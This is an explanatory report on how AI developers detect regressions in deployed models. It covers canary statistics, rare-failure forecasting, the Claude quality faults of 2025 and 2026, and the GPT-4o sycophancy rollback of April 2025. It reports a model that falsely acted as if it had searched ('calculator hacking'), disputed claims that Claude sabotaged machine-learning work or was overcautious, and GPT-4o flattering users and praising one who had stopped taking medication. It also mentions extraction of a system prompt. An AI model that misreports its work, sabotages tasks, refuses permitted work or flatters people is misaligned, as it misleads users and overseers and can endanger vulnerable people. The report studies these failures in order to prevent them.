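The best-known figures on such groups come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of three kinds of trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these percentages into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

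| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI calls the last category emotional reliance, and a later section covers the trials that tracked it over several weeks. The categories overlap, and the company warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve. The estimates count people who show signs of distress, a much larger group than those the model answered badly.

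A canary that reaches a million people would include about 700 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be enough to study if the developer could identify them, but classifiers make mistakes. OpenAI doesn't report its system's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) or specificity (the share of everyone else it correctly leaves unflagged). It acknowledges that it has to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

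A hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 630 of the 700 real cases among the million people. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,300, or about 9,990 people. Only about 6% of the flagged people would be real cases, so the slice meant to remove dilution would consist mostly of unaffected users.

If an update made signs of psychosis or mania 50% more common, the true share would rise from 0.07% to 0.105%, but the share of people flagged would rise only from 1.062% to 1.093%. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about 112,000 people per group with a perfect classifier and about 1.7 million with the imperfect one, or 15 times as many.

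False alarms cause most of that penalty. Raising sensitivity to 100% would lower the factor only from 15 to about 13, while raising specificity to 99.9% would lower it to about 2.5. A larger sample also cannot correct for a classifier that treats the two versions differently. If the new model's writing style raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.03%, the result would look the same as the 50% rise in real cases.

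Some real classifiers produce far fewer false alarms than this one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to grade replies from OpenAI's models in real ChatGPT conversations. It labelled only 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies as extremist content, so its false-alarm rate for that category was at most about 1 in 125,000 on that traffic. The figure does not show how many real cases it missed.

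With a grader that good, some rare regressions are within reach of a canary. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful replies rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000. If the control group is very large, a canary needs roughly 50,000 replies to detect a rise of that size. Extremist replies rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, which takes about 120,000 replies to detect. Harassing replies rose only from 56.0 to 63.4, and detecting that would take about 830,000. (These rates come from different months, so changes in what people asked may explain part of the differences.)

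Distress is harder to grade than hate speech. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies in mental health conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so an automated grader has no firm standard to match.

Developers can avoid much of the counting problem by testing the model offline on the kinds of conversations the vulnerable group has. In the same account, OpenAI reports that its updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 92% of a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. A few dozen conversations would be enough to detect a gap that large. The company chose conversations likely to provoke bad answers, so the scores don't estimate how often bad answers occur in ordinary use. Developers also have to identify the group before they can write such a test.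 OpenAI said it was only now adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Several research groups have tried to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses the randomness of a model's answers. If a developer sends one prompt many times, the share of answers that show the bad behaviour is that prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that produced a refusal once may still produce a harmful answer one time in a thousand, so these probabilities are informative even when every answer in an ordinary test looks fine.

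Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit a failure. Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst prompt in a larger deployment is to elicit one.

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
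3. They fit a straight line and extend it. A test of 1,000 prompts can show what the worst prompt in 100 or in 1,000 looks like, and the line then predicts the worst in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these extremes follow one of three distributions, and the researchers assume the Gumbel distribution.

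The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The forecast probability for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which implies that the forecasts outside the factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average error was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

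Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. All the tests drew the evaluation prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, and the largest jump in scale between the two was about a thousandfold. Real users change what they ask, and people who try to misuse a model adapt to it.

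Later work reduces the compute needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much harm a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. At temperature zero, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

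Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sample from this unsafe copy and give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy. The average of the weights, counting zero for harmless answers, estimates the real model's failure rate. This method matched the results of sampling the real model directly with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, which the developer has, and a reliable automated judge of harm, which is harder to get.

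They also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar problem in ordinary software, where good behaviour on one input is weak evidence of good behaviour on a similar one.

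In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event without access to a model's internals by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-1,000 event can become three steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their method finds prompts that produce fairly bad answers, searches near them for worse ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. It needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating rates in real use.

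Williams and colleagues forecast rates in real use by having a new model answer conversations that users had held with an earlier one. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI measured after release. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would not change, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

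Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, but they claim to detect only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. For that many replies, the rule of three would put the ceiling for an unseen failure at about 1 in 230,000. Their threshold is higher because they assume that their automated audit needs at least ten examples to recognise a new problem, and they allow for up to ten new problems at once. A behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 290 times in 10 million replies. They add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

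A developer can still use forecasts with errors this large to distinguish a failure expected once a month from one expected a hundred times a day, which may be enough to decide on extra safeguards. The forecasts are too imprecise to show that a new version fails 50% more often than the old one. The developer also has to specify the behaviour in advance, except in an open-ended audit like the one at OpenAI.

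### When one failure is enough

These calculations concern rates, but some failures are serious enough to stop a release without measuring a rate. If an AI agent sends a company's private files to a stranger, the engineers who find out will stop the release without waiting for a second case. Several incidents were enough for OpenAI to pause its internal trial of the long-running model described in the first section.

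A single failure can justify a rollback if it is severe, someone notices it, and the evidence connects it to the new version. If the old version causes that kind of failure less than once in 10 million conversations, an equally safe new version would have less than a 0.1% chance of causing one in a canary of 10,000 conversations, so even one is evidence that the new version is less safe.

A staged rollout works better for failures like these than the sample sizes in this section suggest. In the first table, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 67% chance of appearing by the end of the second day and is almost certain to appear by the end of the third. If people report it promptly and the developer recognises it, the developer can stop the release after roughly one to ten failures instead of letting 100 happen each day. An agent's log of its actions also helps engineers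 establish what happened.

Harm to a person in distress is much harder to attribute to an update. More than a million people a week may show signs of suicidal planning while using ChatGPT, so some will come to harm whichever version they use, and a single case isn't enough to show that an update made things worse. A reviewer who reads the conversation may still find that the model wrote something dangerous, and that could be reason enough to stop the release if the conversation reaches them while the canary is still running.

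## Overlapping changes and a moving baseline: the Claude quality faults of 2025 and 2026

Engineers can use a report of a problem to stop a release only if they can tell which change caused it. At a large service, several teams make changes in the same week, and the old version used as the baseline keeps changing too. Anthropic's two postmortems describe six changes that made Claude worse, three in the summer of 2025 and three in the spring of 2026. In both periods, users complained for weeks before engineers found the causes.

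### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model began going by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming option that let the model read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

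The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had handled one message usually received the follow-ups too. Some people therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so customers could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

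On 25 August, engineers misconfigured the servers that use Google's chips. This caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters mentioned earlier, and sometimes obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

A compiler fault began at almost the same time, though its history goes back to the previous year. The model computes token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for Google's chips, converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. Different parts of the program could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers found the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they released a rewrite that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which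 seemed unnecessary.

The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which can also happen with ordinary random sampling.

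Engineers rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September. On 4 September they deployed the routing fix and removed the compiler fault from Haiku 3.5, where they had confirmed it. After user reports, they did the same on Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The routing fix reached the last of Amazon's customers on 18 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

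### Why detection took weeks

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. The company gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples of the faults. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

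Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an ordinary outage on 16 June 2026, when about 10% of requests to several models failed. The company posted its first public notice six minutes after the errors began and ended the incident in about two hours. By contrast, a misrouted request raised no such error, because it returned a normal-looking answer.

A standard canary would also have struggled to detect the routing fault for another reason. If Anthropic had tested a new version of Sonnet 4 in mid-August, both the canary and the control would have sent some requests to the wrong servers. The fault would have lowered both scores and cancelled out of the difference. That helps in judging the new version, but it means a comparison between simultaneous groups can't detect a problem that affects both.

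The harm also depended on changes made weeks or months apart. In the earlier example, where a fault doubles a 1% thumbs-down rate among affected users, detecting it in the average takes 24 million ratings per group if it affects 0.8% of traffic, but only about 65,000 at 16%. A separate change made the fault that much easier to see 24 days after engineers introduced it. The bug in the approximate method did little harm until someone removed a workaround added the previous December. A canary tests a change against the system as it is that day, so it can't show how the change will combine with later ones.

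### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code rather than in the servers or the model. The first was a lower default reasoning effort, in force from 4 March to 7 April. Anthropic made this change deliberately after its tests found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the drop in intelligence.

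The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money for people who returned to old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it later. It also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cached copy expires after a period of inactivity. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, which left less text to process from scratch. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The repeated clearing also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits ran out unusually fast.

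The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One, on how the servers queue messages, ran only inside the company, so staff were not testing under the same conditions as the public. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public build. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. When engineers later had Claude models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

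The third change was the length limit in the system prompt, which had passed weeks of testing. Anthropic released it on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7, a wordier model whose responses it was meant to shorten. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 that day got a new model and a new prompt together, so a comparison with the previous week could not separate their effects. Only later line-by-line tests isolated the 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

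The table shows which of the three changes a user of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 could meet on a given date.

| User | 4–25 March | 26 March–6 April | 7–9 April | 10–15 April | 16–20 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, new sessions | Lower effort | Lower effort | None | None | Length limit |
| Default effort, resumes idle sessions | Lower effort | Lower effort, possibly lost reasoning | Possibly lost reasoning | None | Length limit |
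| Chose high effort, new sessions | None | None | None | None | Length limit |
| Chose high effort, resumes idle sessions | None | Possibly lost reasoning | Possibly lost reasoning | None | Length limit |
| Uses the model directly, without Claude Code | None | None | None | None | None |

Two colleagues with different habits could have had quite different experiences with the same model on 1 April. A weekly average over all users would have drifted down, partly recovered and dipped again, without a clear step on any release date. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

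### Many small causes at OpenAI

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its tool for programmers, after launching a new model for it on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the Codex team's own use of the tool nor its main product metrics showed a problem. Engineers then spent a week testing possible explanations and found several small causes rather than a single large one.

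Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. In more sessions, the conversation outgrew the model's context window, so the model summarised it and started afresh. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A bug in the token-selection code made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, and the team's evaluations suggested that simpler setups worked better.

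The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that let engineers turn a change on gradually, and planned to remove 80 more. Flags are a common way to stage rollouts, but each one adds a possible difference between two users. In principle, 60 on-off flags allow about a billion billion combinations. Few would ever occur, but an engineer trying to reproduce a complaint needs to know which one the user had.

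Tibo reports that a better feedback command helped most, because it let engineers trace a complaint to the exact conversation and the machine that handled it. The company also moved all its staff to the same setup as the public. Anthropic similarly promised in April 2026 to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

### Complaints as an alarm

Users noticed all these problems before the companies explained them, which suggests that developers should use complaints to help detect regressions. This is hard because complaints arrive constantly, even when the developer has changed nothing, and rarely identify a cause.

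Anthropic's response to Claude Code users in 2026 shows how a partial explanation can delay a fuller one. In early April, Boris Cherny, who leads the product, replied to critics on Hacker News as bcherny, calling medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. He did not mention the bug that discarded reasoning, which was still active. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) was still reporting the effort setting as his explanation. After the 23 April postmortem, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) described users who felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong.

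Even a carefully documented complaint can have a baseline problem. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed her team's logs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* puts at 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. TechRadar reports that an automatic check for behaviour such as giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission went from no violations in early March to about ten a day afterwards. The timing fits the changes that Anthropic later confirmed.

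Cherny also responded to a claim that the depth of reasoning had already fallen by about 67% in late February, before any of those changes. He replied that Claude Code no longer stored the reasoning in its local transcripts, so an analysis of those files would show a drop even if the model reasoned as much as before. He also acknowledged that since 9 February the model had set the length of its own reasoning, a change the company had tested and considered an improvement. Outsiders can't determine how much of the apparent February decline was real.

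Other outside measurements differed widely. Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Both could be right, because the two firms measured different things over different periods, but an engineer could not have worked out from either figure what to roll back.

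Complaints also come mainly from people who are watching the model work. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone working interactively sees a drop in quality and can correct it, while in an automated pipeline the drop may stay hidden until several tasks later.

Later complaints have been even harder to judge. In November 2026, users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging machine-learning work. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes one developer's evidence, which compared a model Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one Google's Gemini had trained for 4,000. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything and blamed ordinary mistakes and excessive caution. He did admit one error from June, when safeguards affected some language-model research for the first two days after Fable 5 launched.

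Some users had asked Claude what it had done. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports the founder Drew Breunig's objection that the answers prove nothing, because after a failed session the model nearly always apologises, even if its decision was right. A single project trained by each model is also weak evidence, because results vary so much between identical runs.

### Users become harder to please

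Complaints can also rise when the model hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt and read answers from two models. They vote for one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and only then learn the models' names.

The analysis included only votes between models with fixed versions, meaning that the company had published a dated snapshot or the weights were public. That left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall level of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

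The ranking of the models was much steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend. That share had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes. The models also improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that rated both answers bad was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

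Chen and colleagues checked whether something other than the voters could explain the rise. The rise remained when they controlled for prompt language, subject and difficulty, and when they looked only within periods between website changes. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, at 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had already grown used to better models elsewhere.

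The study has several limits. Arena's visitors chose to spend time comparing models, so they may differ from ordinary users. The log identifies voters only by network address. It doesn't include the text of prompts, so prompts could have become harder in ways the labels missed. The data end in August 2024, before coding agents such as Claude Code existed, and nobody knows whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

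If they have, the effect on a four-day canary would be small, about 0.2 points, and it would cancel out in a comparison with a simultaneous control group because both groups would be equally demanding. It would matter much more in before-and-after comparisons. Over the 47 days from the first Claude Code change to the last repair, a rise of 1.71 points a month would add up to about 2.6 points, which is larger than many regressions a developer would want to catch. A fixed alarm threshold, such as a maximum thumbs-down rate, would also go off more often every month even if the model had no fault.

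In both of Anthropic's incidents, users were right that something had changed, so using this finding to dismiss their complaints would have been a mistake.

### Small losses that add up

A developer normally compares each new version with the one before it. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks and each of ten updates lowers that rate by half a percentage point, the final rate is 75%. The table applies the earlier power formula to a comparison with the previous version and to a comparison with the original version.

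| Update | True success rate | Tasks per group, against the previous version | Tasks per group, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| 2 | 79% | 103,000 | 25,600 |
| 4 | 78% | 107,000 | 6,500 |
| 6 | 77% | 110,000 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 75% | 117,000 | 1,100 |

Each version scores half a point below the one before, so detecting the loss between them takes more than 100,000 tasks. The loss relative to the original grows with every update, so detecting it takes fewer tasks each time. A developer who compares each version with the previous one on 2,900 tasks per group has about an even chance of seeing no significant drop in any of the ten updates. The same test against the original would probably flag the sixth update and almost certainly the tenth.

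A larger sample would not stop small losses from accumulating if a team's release rule tolerates them. If a new version passes whenever it is no more than one point worse than the last, ten successive versions can all pass and leave users ten points worse off.

Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than the standard one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can pass and become the comparison treatment for the next trial, lowering the standard over successive trials. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends setting the margin partly from the trials that originally compared the reference drug with a placebo, instead of only from the latest head-to-head result.

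Mixing between the groups makes the problem worse. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Something similar can happen in a live test of a model if users change accounts or a fault sends their requests to the wrong version. If a tenth of each group received the other group's version, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth, so the developer would need about 56% more data to detect it.

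### Frozen reference versions

The obvious remedy is to keep an old version unchanged and compare each new version with both it and its immediate predecessor. Chen and colleagues show that frozen models can also correct for rising standards. Of their 18 models with enough votes to study individually, 17 seemed to get significantly worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. This reduced the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures, because users' needs may have grown and a developer would want to know if the product no longer meets them.

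Developers can do the same offline with a fixed set of prompts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing every update on a persistent regression set, plus a fresh set that reflects how use has changed. It also defines a measure of drift, the probability that two consecutive versions handle the same request differently:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Here g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a person. A change may be an improvement, so engineers can only use the measure to find requests to inspect, and it doesn't detect answers that get worse but are still answers. Nor can the rates for successive updates simply be added together. If each of ten updates changes the outcome on 1% of requests, the final version could differ from the original on anywhere from 0% to 10% of them,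 depending on how many changes reverse earlier ones. Engineers can only find the total by comparing those two versions directly.

Keeping a reference model unchanged takes more than storing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to check from outside whether a hosted model has changed. The researchers repeatedly requested a single token and its probability, and looked for shifts that ordinary noise would not explain. They did this every hour for more than four months at 189 access points run by ten companies, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to be stable. Two companies declined to give details when asked, and one of them said it made changes regularly. A business that builds on such a service could measure a regression in its own product without having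 changed anything.

A developer's own reference has the same weakness if it runs on the same servers as the new version. Anthropic's three faults of 2025 were in the serving system, so an old model on the same servers could have declined along with the new one and hidden the loss. To detect such a fault, a developer would need to keep the old serving code running too, or save the reference's scores from before the change. Chen and colleagues point out that saved answers also give human raters a stricter anchor than a saved model does, because neither the prompt nor the answer can change between ratings.

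## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a regression that did well in its live test

The Claude faults slipped through mostly because Anthropic's tests showed little or no decline. OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, when its A/B test clearly favoured a GPT-4o update that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

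Two accounts describe the decision from inside the company. OpenAI published the first on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. In November, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published the second, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

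### Changes that looked good separately

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They involved memory (ChatGPT's use of a person's past conversations), fresher data and a new reward signal. The new signal came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training pushed the model towards the kind of answer users had approved. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

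Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal has 90% of the weight in training and user approval has 10%. An accurate answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. A change that moves ten percentage points of weight from the main signal to approval leaves the accurate answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.66. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.69 to 0.68. Engineers who tested either change alone would see the model still favouring accuracy.

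OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that the company gave too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The system prompt may also have played a part. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a critical summary by four former US government technologists, quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted that message, in which OpenAI told the model to match the user's "vibe". In the version he extracted after the rollback, OpenAI told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI changed the prompt and the model within about a day of each other, so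 outsiders can't separate the two effects.

### Choosing the winner

Only Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. A version that employees called HH performed best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says only that the small number of people who tried the model seemed to like it.

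Picking the candidate with the best A/B score can itself select for a fault. Suppose five candidates vary independently in usefulness and flattery, and the two qualities contribute equally to the score. On average, the winner will be both more useful and more flattering than a typical candidate, each by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the developer gets a real improvement along with a regression.

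Nor was the A/B test an independent check on the new reward signal, because thumbs ratings were among the metrics that OpenAI used to judge it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them from test users whether it has become more helpful or only more agreeable. (The next section covers the research on why people reward agreement.)

The sample sizes discussed earlier don't help here. As far as either account shows, the test correctly measured what users liked. A larger test would probably have produced the same result with more confidence.

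### The decision to launch

The table sets out the signals OpenAI had before and after the release, and who reports each one.

| Signal | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good | OpenAI |
| A/B test, users' opinion of the answers | Favoured the update | Both accounts |
| A/B test, daily return | Favoured the update | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
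| Expert testers | Something felt off | Both accounts |
| Sycophancy evaluation before release | Did not exist | Both accounts |
| Two days of monitoring after release | Behaviour fell short of expectations | OpenAI |
| Public complaints after release | Obvious, excessive flattery | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. It was also researching mirroring (copying the user's manner) and emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

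Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned about the problem. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The article's narrative places the channel before the launch but gives no date for it.

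Both versions could be partly true, because a team can discuss a fault in a chat channel without recording it as a formal test result. But they imply different failures. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI lacked a test that could check whether it was justified. If they had identified the fault, the people who approved the launch had the relevant information and gave more weight to the metrics.

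OpenAI writes that it had to choose whether to go by the positive evaluations and A/B results or by the testers' subjective concerns, and that it launched because of the positive signals from users. It calls this decision "the wrong call". Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake of the episode was overriding the testers because of the automated tests and A/B results. Neither OpenAI nor Willison says who approved the release or what result would have stopped it, and Georgetown Law lists both among its open questions.

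### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April, going from a small A/B test to all its users in about a day. Google's tenfold schedule would have taken four days. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and later regretted not announcing it properly, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, did post on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

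Users started complaining right away. They posted conversations in which ChatGPT called them geniuses, and in one it said that a user's mock proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Other examples were more worrying. Georgetown Law cites a case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth.

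OpenAI watched early use, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Engineers changed the system prompt late that day. They started the full rollback on Monday and spread it over about 24 hours to avoid causing new problems. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that all users were on an older version by late Tuesday.

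OpenAI doesn't identify the internal signals or say whether they would have been enough without the complaints. The public evidence suggests that people who noticed the flattery and objected to it did most to expose the fault. They had little influence on the A/B test because they were a small share of the users it averaged over. In an OpenAI podcast episode (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that a small fraction of "power users" had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users had not noticed it.

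### A fault in the version OpenAI restored

A flaw that both versions share, like Anthropic's routing fault, cancels out in an A/B test. If HH and the version it replaced both flattered people too much, the test could have shown which one users preferred but not whether either was acceptable. A rollback has the same problem, since it restores whatever faults the earlier version had.

There is good evidence that this happened. While OpenAI was working on fixes, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic, which implies that the trouble began before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back only to GG, a sycophantic version from late March, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also report that in March, at least three weeks before HH, Altman and other leaders received an influx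 of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had.

Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as a GPT-4o release from November 2024. OpenAI said it had gone back to "the previous GPT-4o version", which fits a March release better, and the employees' account also points to March. The company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the restored model only as an earlier one with "more balanced behavior".

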